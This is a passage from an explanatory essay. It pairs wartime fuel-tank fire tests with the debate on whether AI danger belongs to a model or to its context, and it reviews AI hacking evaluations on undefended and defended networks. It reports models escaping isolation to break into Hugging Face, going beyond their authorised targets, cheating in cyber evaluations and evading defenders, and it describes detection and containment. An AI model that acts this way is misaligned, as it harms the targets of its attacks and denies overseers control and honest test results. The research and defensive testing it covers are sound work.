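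That was too optimistic, because sealing a hole does not necessarily prevent ignition. *Fire Protection of Petrol Tanks*, an article in the *Aeronautical Journal*, lists three problems: stopping a bullet from igniting the petrol, sealing the leak, and preventing a fire after a crash. Britain tried to solve the last two at once and fell behind. Dowding wrote that the Germans already had good self-sealing tanks, but the British had insisted that theirs also be crash-proof, which made the experimental tanks too heavy and cumbersome.

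A working seal cuts off fuel to a fire and leaves less for the next bullet to ignite. Stein and Torsch list the chance that a tank does not seal as another factor in the probability of a kill, but their worked example has no separate figure for it. If half the tanks in that example sealed in time to prevent a fatal fire, the chance of destruction per hit would fall from 0.0036 to 0.0018 with the same bullet. Williams says that the .303-inch guns became less effective as air forces rapidly fitted self-sealing tanks and armour, though the armour makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the tanks.

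The protection also depended on the kind of bullet. Most American self-sealing tanks had to withstand a set number of half-inch armour-piercing bullets, which made clean punctures. An incendiary bullet could burn the rubber, and its nose often broke up and tore out a piece of the tank, so the hole stayed open. Jagged shell fragments of about the same weight as the half-inch bullet had a similar effect. A tank that had passed its test against armour-piercing bullets could therefore still fail against incendiary bullets or shell fragments.

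Designers also had to choose how far to put the tank from the aircraft's skin. If the two touched, a bullet that ignited on the skin had no air gap in which to light the fuel spray, so the first hit was less likely to start a fire. But the torn metal could bend inwards and hold the hole open, which made the next hit more dangerous. Stein and Torsch expected one spacing to be the most dangerous for a given bullet arriving straight on, and doubted that it would be the same one at other angles.

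Another defence was to replace the air above the fuel with a gas that would not support burning. Soviet aircraft used this method from the beginning of the Second World War, according to Stein and Torsch. British officials wrongly believed in 1916 that inert gas protected the Zeppelins, but the idea was sound.

### Test targets and real aircraft

American experimenters had earlier measured how often incendiary bullets ignited a replica of part of a Heinkel, a German bomber. The replica was a frame holding sheets of aluminium alloy and a fuel tank. Stein and Torsch printed those results beside their own, which came from firing at real P-38 wings, and the ignition rates differed. They attributed this to differences in structure and airflow, since they had blown air over the P-38 wings, whereas the replica stood in still air. Because both the structure and the airflow differed, nobody can say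 how much each contributed to the disagreement.

Airflow probably mattered. Stein and Torsch used the engine of a second aircraft to blow air over the wings at 80 to 100 miles per hour, and found it extremely effective at putting out fires that started on the outside. Often they saw only smoke until they shut the engine off, and then a large fire flared up. Other tests, at the Army's Wright Field, indicated that a fire still burning at about 110 miles per hour would not blow out at any speed, probably because its source was inside the aircraft. A test in still air would therefore tend to overstate how many fires would survive in flight.

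The P-38 wings were a more realistic target than the replica, but they were still on the ground. Air force and navy experts therefore estimated the last probability in the chain, that a fire would be fatal, by looking at each burnt wing and judging whether the aircraft would have fallen in flight. Few hits caused fires, so the experts had few cases to judge and the resulting curves were erratic. This estimate is partly opinion, while the figures for perforation and ignition rest on direct observation.

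Laboratory tests on fuel vapour could also be misleading. Tests with an electric spark indicated that kerosene vapour would not explode at sea level below about 96°F (36°C). When experimenters used half-inch incendiary bullets, they got explosions at −20°F (−29°C). The temperature outside an aeroplane was also a poor guide to the temperature of its fuel. As a B-24 bomber climbed to about 32,000 feet, the outside air cooled from 102°F to −25°F, but the fuel cooled only from 110°F to 92°F.

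Some differences between the test and the real setting turned out not to matter. Firing at replica Heinkel tanks showed no significant difference in ignition between sea level and 20,000 feet, although Stein and Torsch expected thin air to make fires much less likely at greater heights.

British testers met the same problem with plain steel bullets, which can throw sparks when they hit iron or steel. In ground trials that Dowding describes in The London Gazette, the second such bullet to hit a Blenheim, a British bomber, set it on fire. He warned that this result would not carry over to German aircraft, because they did not normally contain much iron or steel.

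## Whether danger belongs to an AI model or to its situation

Dowding's warning about the Blenheim test has a counterpart in the debate about AI. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

### The argument from missing context

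Harmful and harmless projects often need the same output. A phishing email tries to trick its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, and an honest colleague could write the same thing. The harm comes from the linked page or the attachment, which a criminal need not show the model when asking it to write the email. Since the model can't tell the criminal's request from the colleague's, it has to write both emails or refuse both, and refusing both would make it useless for marketing and ordinary office work.

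Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and in disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping. A propagandist can use a model that never lies, because misleading stories that are literally true can be more effective than false ones. In research they cite, such stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. The propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

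They conclude that safety questions need a stated context and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The claim that the model lacks context was stronger in March 2024, when most people used models through a chat window. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and collects the passwords has every part of the fraud in its context. The attacker can still hide the purpose by giving each part to a separate agent, but then has to plan and assemble the parts, which is some of the work the agent was supposed to do.

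Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think developers can reasonably refuse all requests for nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. So even when a model lacks context, whether it should refuse depends on how much harmless use would be lost.

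Safety engineers have long assessed machines in context, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They contrast it with "upstream" safety work, such as testing whether a general-purpose model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A carmaker can decide which roads its car will use, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance, so some upstream testing is hard to avoid.

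### Differences between models

Even if context always matters, some models may contribute far more to harm than others in almost any context. Suppose that model A's success rate, s(A, E), is higher than model B's, s(B, E), in every environment E that is likely to occur. We could then say that model A is more dangerous than model B without knowing E, although we would need to know E to say how dangerous model A is.

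Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. By this measure, they judged that the open models of the time added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk from non-consensual intimate images. They also want red teams to give early warning when models become able to automate a complex cyberattack, although the defences would be outside the model.

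Their argument also has less force against restricting a model than against training it to refuse. A model that lacks context can't refuse only the harmful requests, but a developer can still withhold the model, offer it only to trusted customers or leave some material out of its training. These measures also burden harmless users, but the developer can weigh that burden without knowing what any particular user intends. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies along similar lines that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That claim is about where to intervene, which can differ from where the danger comes from, as when a helmet protects a cyclist from traffic.

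The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Some of these depend on a model's propensities. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the two models faced the same test, the difference came from the models, though the newer one may have been better at recognising a test. Context matters too, because OpenAI measured the 48% without the safeguards it uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra's result may not extend to later versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described its successor, GPT-6.2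 Astra, as "pretty misaligned".

### Keys and locks

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this question about dispositions, which are tendencies or powers to respond in a certain way under suitable conditions. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the many words philosophers have used for dispositions.

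A property is intrinsic if an exact copy of the object would have it in any surroundings, and extrinsic if it depends partly on the surroundings. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) reports that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, and that Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic. One of McKitrick's examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If the owner replaces the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed.

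Park sides with Johnston, Molnar and Lewis, partly because of the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. A key alone in the universe would still have a shape that could turn any matching lock. McKitrick could agree and still say that the key has lost its power to open a particular door.

Both descriptions of the key are useful, and so are the corresponding descriptions of a model. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in an old version of file-sharing software, and a hospital runs that version. When the hospital updates its software, the model loses the power to break into the hospital by that route, but it keeps the power to exploit the flaw wherever the old version is still running. Someone who says only that the model "can hack" could mean either power.

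A disposition may be intrinsic and still need a partner to produce its effect. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes paired dispositions, in which two things are disposed to respond to each other and produce the response jointly. An incendiary bullet is disposed to ignite a mixture of hydrogen and air, and the mixture is disposed to catch fire when it meets a flame. Even if both dispositions are intrinsic, neither the bullet nor the gas can produce the fire alone.

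### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this philosophical work to language models. They say, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add, for example, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

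One proposed test of why a model gives an answer is to change the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also answer the original question correctly, but it would fail when 23 became 24. This test can also catch a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark.

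Their full definition requires at least one set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds, across a range of suitable tasks, whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. If r(M, B) is the rate at which model M succeeds when it tries under conditions B, then M has the capability when the maximum of r(M, B) over all B is high enough. Each measured rate depends on both the model and the conditions, but the maximum depends only on the model. A capability can therefore belong to a model even though it is observable only in some environment.

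A capability defined in this way, like a hazard in the cancer agency's sense, requires only that favourable circumstances exist. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability even though he may fail in a badly lit room. A model may likewise fail with a poor prompt and succeed with a better one.

Harding and Sharadin say that the reliability threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be worrying. For others, the threshold depends on how many times an attacker can try. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 20 attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the first failure gets the attacker caught, the chance stays at 10%.

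Harding and Sharadin also define deployment-specific abilities. Testers assess these using only the tasks and conditions that will arise when the model is in use. A model that has memorised answers has no general ability to solve the problems, but it may have the deployment-specific ability if it is never given a new problem. They treat what people can do with a model as a separate question. A model that cannot write malicious software unaided might still enable inexperienced programmers to write it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about bioterrorists mainly concerns this kind of help.

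### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) sorts capabilities by the affordances they require. An affordance is a possibility for action that a system's surroundings give it, such as internet access.

| Capability | What it covers | Example from Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everything the system could do given any affordances at all | A chatbot in storage could hold a conversation if someone loaded and ran it |
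| Contextual | What it can do now, with the affordances it has | A system that is good at browsing cannot browse the web without internet access |
| Reachable | What it can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it is | A system that cannot add six-digit numbers could use its web access to find a calculator |

Reachable capabilities matter most for containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from the internet but could break out, so attacking an outside company was a reachable capability for them rather than a contextual one. People can also supply a missing affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access.

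Lewis described a similar, more general case, in which an object lacks a disposition but is certain to gain it as soon as the relevant stimulus arrives, in time to respond. He called such a lack "finkish". For example, a system might have no calculator but find one whenever it faces a sum. Any test of its present equipment would suggest that it cannot add, even though it would add when asked to.

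According to Sharkey and colleagues, extra affordances increase a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities, which by definition already allow for every possible affordance. Absolute capabilities are therefore impossible to measure directly. Testers can try only so many setups, so their best result is a lower limit on what the system could do.

If every affordance counts toward a model's capabilities, almost any system can do almost anything. A weak model with access to a strong one could forward hard questions to it and return the answers. It would be odd to say that the weak model has the strong one's capabilities, although the result might be just as useful to an attacker.

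The two frameworks also disagree about where the model ends and the environment begins. Suppose a company adds a manual on hacking software to the instructions that a model reads before every conversation, and the model can now carry out attacks. Sharkey and colleagues count these instructions as part of the AI system, so adding the manual creates a system with different capabilities, which may need a new audit. Harding and Sharadin count them as background conditions, so if the model can follow the manual, it already had the capability and the original testers missed it. Harding and Sharadin say the boundary is largely a matter of convention, and that software complex enough may amount to a new model. Where the boundary is drawn still affects who has to do the testing.

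### ARC-AGI-3 scores under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects it to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

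| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard runs all cost more, so a smaller budget does not explain their lower scores. The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Raising it from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 percentage points with the Standard harness but by only 0.2 with the adapter.

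The gap persisted in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard setup in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. Using the adapter raised GPT-6.2's score by 29.7 points, while replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 had raised the best standard score by 7.6 points.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws too sharp a contrast between harness and model for the earlier version. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and the model still has to work out the games. Playing with the Standard harness is like solving a long puzzle with no memory of earlier moves except a page of notes. Someone who does badly under those conditions but well with a normal memory can solve the puzzle. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the higher score is better evidence of what the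 model can do, provided the adapter doesn't supply any answers.

The standard score compares models under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but lower than Astra's score with a software harness suited to it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but if scores on a hacking benchmark depended on the harness in the same way, a company with a danger threshold of 80% could put GPT-6.2 Astra on either side of it by choosing the harness.

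### An attack on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. This kind of encryption is meant to resist quantum computers and relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

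The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For example, an algorithm that takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 1,024, compared with 2³⁰ for *n*³ and 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ. Reducing 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major theoretical advance, but the algorithm would still be far too slow to use. These figures illustrate the type of growth and are not estimates for Anthropic's algorithm.

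An attacker who wants to read someone's messages with such an algorithm needs a quantum computer that can run it and a target that relies on one of the affected problems at a size the algorithm can handle. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging secret keys and signing documents digitally. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December, in the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it remained confident in its standards.

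The attack currently fails against these standards, much as an incendiary bullet fails to ignite helium. Helium will never burn, but a better algorithm might break a standard that withstands the current one. The review group expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The danger also depends on how long a message must stay secret. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, when better algorithms or machines exist, so a message that must stay secret for 30 years is more exposed than one that matters for a day.

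The model's capability is separate from the attack's power. The model was able to discover a new algorithm, which would be impressive even if nobody ever built a suitable quantum computer. Once the algorithm is published, people can use it without the model. Restricting access to Claude might prevent similar discoveries, including ones that help defenders, but it would not undo this one.

### What the model and the environment each contribute

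A model's absolute capabilities and propensities go with every copy of it. The environment supplies affordances, targets and defences, along with whatever the user already has. Harm and any success rate result only from the combination of model and environment.

| Case | From the model or weapon | From the environment | Only from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airship | A burning bullet | Hydrogen mixed with air | A fatal fire |
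| Phishing | A persuasive email | A fake web page and a trusting reader | A stolen password |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Skill at working out rules and plans | A way to keep earlier reasoning | A score near 100% |
| Lattice attack | A new algorithm | Vulnerable encryption and a quantum computer | Decrypted messages |

It makes no sense to divide a joint result into shares. We can't credit 70.3 points to GPT-6.2 Astra alone and the other 29.7 to the adapter, because the standard score also depended on a harness, and neither harness would score anything without a model. How much a better model helps also depends on the setup. Replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 raised the score by 7.6 points with the Standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter, where the score was already close to the maximum.

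Multiplying the contributions, as in the probability chain for a bullet and a fuel tank, works only for a specified route to harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject both the idea that more capable AI simply means more danger and any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access. They point out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so the total risk can be high even when one factor is low. For an agent that acts alone, however, autonomy and access may be decisive. An administrator who gives such an agent the password to a power company's control system greatly increases the danger without changing the model.

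## Cyberattack tests on undefended and defended networks

Researchers have tested AI hacking agents on targets ranging from single puzzles to simulated company networks with active defenders. The same agent can do far better on one target than on another. A few experiments have changed only the target, like firing the same bullets at hydrogen and then at helium.

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each task tests one or two skills. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must combine many steps, moving from machine to machine until it controls the whole network.

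Some ranges are better protected than others. A hardened range has stronger security controls, which, like a self-sealing fuel tank, make an attack harder without anyone reacting to it. An actively defended range also has people or software that look for intruders and respond. Many published results come from ranges with neither kind of protection.

CTF tasks no longer provide much information about the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its own CTF set because recent models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known flaw in a browser component and must produce a working attack. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

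### Mythos Preview on undefended ranges

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to the report, Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

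An agent can be good at single steps and still rarely finish a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance *p* of success and one failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be *p*³². A completion rate of 30% would then need a *p* of about 96%, and a rate of 60% would need about 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often try again, but the example shows that a small gain in reliability can double the completion rate.

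By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This is weak evidence of improvement because there were so few attempts: 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

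The scores also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who used more computing could probably expect a higher success rate on the same network.

These ranges were easier than many real networks. The agent started with access to the network, and the ranges had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

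The 32-step example shows why the absence of defenders could matter so much. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing and removing the agent at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. Against defenders, staying unnoticed can matter as much as being able to break in. Even an agent that never failed a step would finish only about 19% of the time, but if its chance of being noticed at each step fell to 1%, it would finish about 72% of the time.

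In July 2026 AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. That month it also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to read the records of successful runs as well as count them.

### A hardened range with nobody watching

AISI built its newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The builders of the earlier range The Last Ones arranged its weaknesses into a chain that led to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so an agent has to find a way in that the builders did not intend.

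GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
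| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%, so the small sample is less of a problem here. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

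OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy might have concluded that this degree of hardening kept AI agents out. That conclusion would have been out of date within two months, even though the network had not changed.

Three features of the test made success easier than it would be for a criminal attacking a real company. Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. The results are strong evidence that hardening alone did not stop these two models, but they don't show what a team that could respond to the intrusion would have achieved.

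The British authorities issued a warning without waiting for that experiment. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that NCSC was urging organisations to review their risk assessments.

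### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the bullet case. An AI agent attacked a network, first without and then with an AI defender present. The defender could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. It ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The attacking agents used leading commercial models because alias2-mini was a poor attacker.

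In the summary figures, attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on networks without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time on networks with them. Subtracting one set of figures from the other would be a mistake because they cover different networks. The 41% comes from eight scenarios on MHBench, an open-source platform, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 flags in total. Another undefended result, 52%, comes from a commercial training lab that does not let testers install a defender.

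Four scenarios allow a direct comparison. The table shows what the attacker captured in each against Opus 4.6 or the best defensive arrangement.

| Scenario | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence network | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network, 13 machines | 11 machines | About 6 machines |

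On the company network the attacker also progressed three times more slowly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it took over 45% fewer machines, which would be a fall from 11 to 6. The 55% in their summary therefore seems to be six as a share of the earlier 11. Six is 46% of the network's 13 machines.

The effect of defence looks larger when the scenarios are matched than it does in the summary figures, but four networks are a small sample, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose favourable conditions for two of them. They tried three defensive arrangements on MHBench: a defender at a bottleneck in the network, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender controlling all the machines. The zeros are the results for whichever arrangement worked best. Each MHBench session lasted only an hour, so defenders that held out might have failed against a longer attack.

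The outcome on the company network depended heavily on the defender's competence. When alias2-mini defended it, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had taken with no defender. On the military network, alias2-mini did as well as Opus 4.6, though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to protection that was already in place.

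Several of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and has a commercial interest in the result. Its article *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the same figures to promote automated defence. The comparison is still soundly designed, and the failure of alias2-mini on the company network does little to promote the model.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because each advance helps both sides. This is plausible, and they cite an earlier experiment in which attacking and defending agents performed about equally well. But the argument depends on defenders upgrading as fast as attackers, and some organisations may keep using older models. Even if both sides use the same new model, it may have improved more at one task than the other.

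### Decoys, alarms and staying unnoticed

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, included some defences in a larger set of tests. The tests used eight company-style networks with 156 machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. The researchers gave six AI systems the same instructions and budgets. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the network tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks. With more specific hints, these figures rose to 46.3% and 33.0%, so the same model is more useful to an attacker who already knows something about a network.

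Some of the networks contained security software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that honest users have no reason to touch. The agents often gave themselves away by triggering the honeypots or leaving warning signs, although some of them got past the security software. The 31.7% score combines defended and undefended networks, so it doesn't measure how much difference the defences made. The agents' behaviour is more informative here than their score, because they made the kind of mistakes that would have had no consequences on a range without alarms.

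In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise that tested several models on a copy of AISI's own cloud computing platform, with the same detection systems as the original. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that the researcher should not see. One model found a route with five separate steps, for less than £150 in computing. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other people's credentials. Whether this network counts as defended depends on which alerting system its owner has bought and whether somebody acts on the alerts in time.

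The consultancy Booz Allen found that a network it described as defended did not stop the strongest model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm tested 18 models without supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the whole intrusion. Mythos scored 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a harness that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. A defence that had held against Sonnet 5 alone would have needed retesting with the harness. Booz Allen also sells a defensive product and says its methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%, a figure that nobody outside the firm has checked.

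Models do not necessarily get better at hiding as they get better at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges. The average success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. This is limited evidence because the set is so small, but it suggests that Astra's improvement over Sol may be smaller against alert defenders than on an unwatched network. A later model could improve at evasion too, and testers would then have to measure the effect of defenders again.

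### Attacks on real software

A simulated network may contain weaknesses that real ones lack, so Irregular also tests models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of these 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest ones, and Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One of Astra's successes depended on how the target was configured. Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines harmful code from a web page. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

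OpenAI's own tests had a different outcome. Its experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both hardened and widely used, and supervised the model without giving it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some security features of the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

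The two sets of results need not conflict, because the targets and working conditions differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. Irregular's agents had no public internet access, which was a sensible precaution given that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Astra's failures against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests therefore show how it performed under those conditions. Its successes in OpenAI's tests show that it could successfully attack at least two hardened products when it had more help and time.

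OpenAI's first test lacked security features, which changed the results, much as the differences between the replica Heinkel tanks and real aircraft did. The size of the effect is known for OpenAI's test, where the missing features saved the attacker about 12 hours.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the value of this initiative, Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million. The aim was to make the targets harder to attack before attackers had a comparable model. Withholding the model reduces exposure only until someone else has a similar one, but repairing a flaw stops attackers from using it whatever model they have, provided that the people who run the software install the repair.

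LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Mythos Preview discovered 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and The Next Web credits Mythos with finding 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in May alone. But these counts are a poor measure of how much danger the programme has removed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that the vulnerable code may never run in the product as people use it, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. Such a flaw poses little danger, like an incendiary bullet passing through an empty wing.

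Repairing most of the flaws may also protect a system less than it seems to. In an invented example, a system has 30 usable flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker needs only one flaw, and the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the owner repairs half of the flaws, the probability falls only to 79%, and after 27 repairs it is still 27%. Early repairs do little unless the owner goes on to fix most of the remaining flaws, or unless they remove the ones attackers would be most likely to find.

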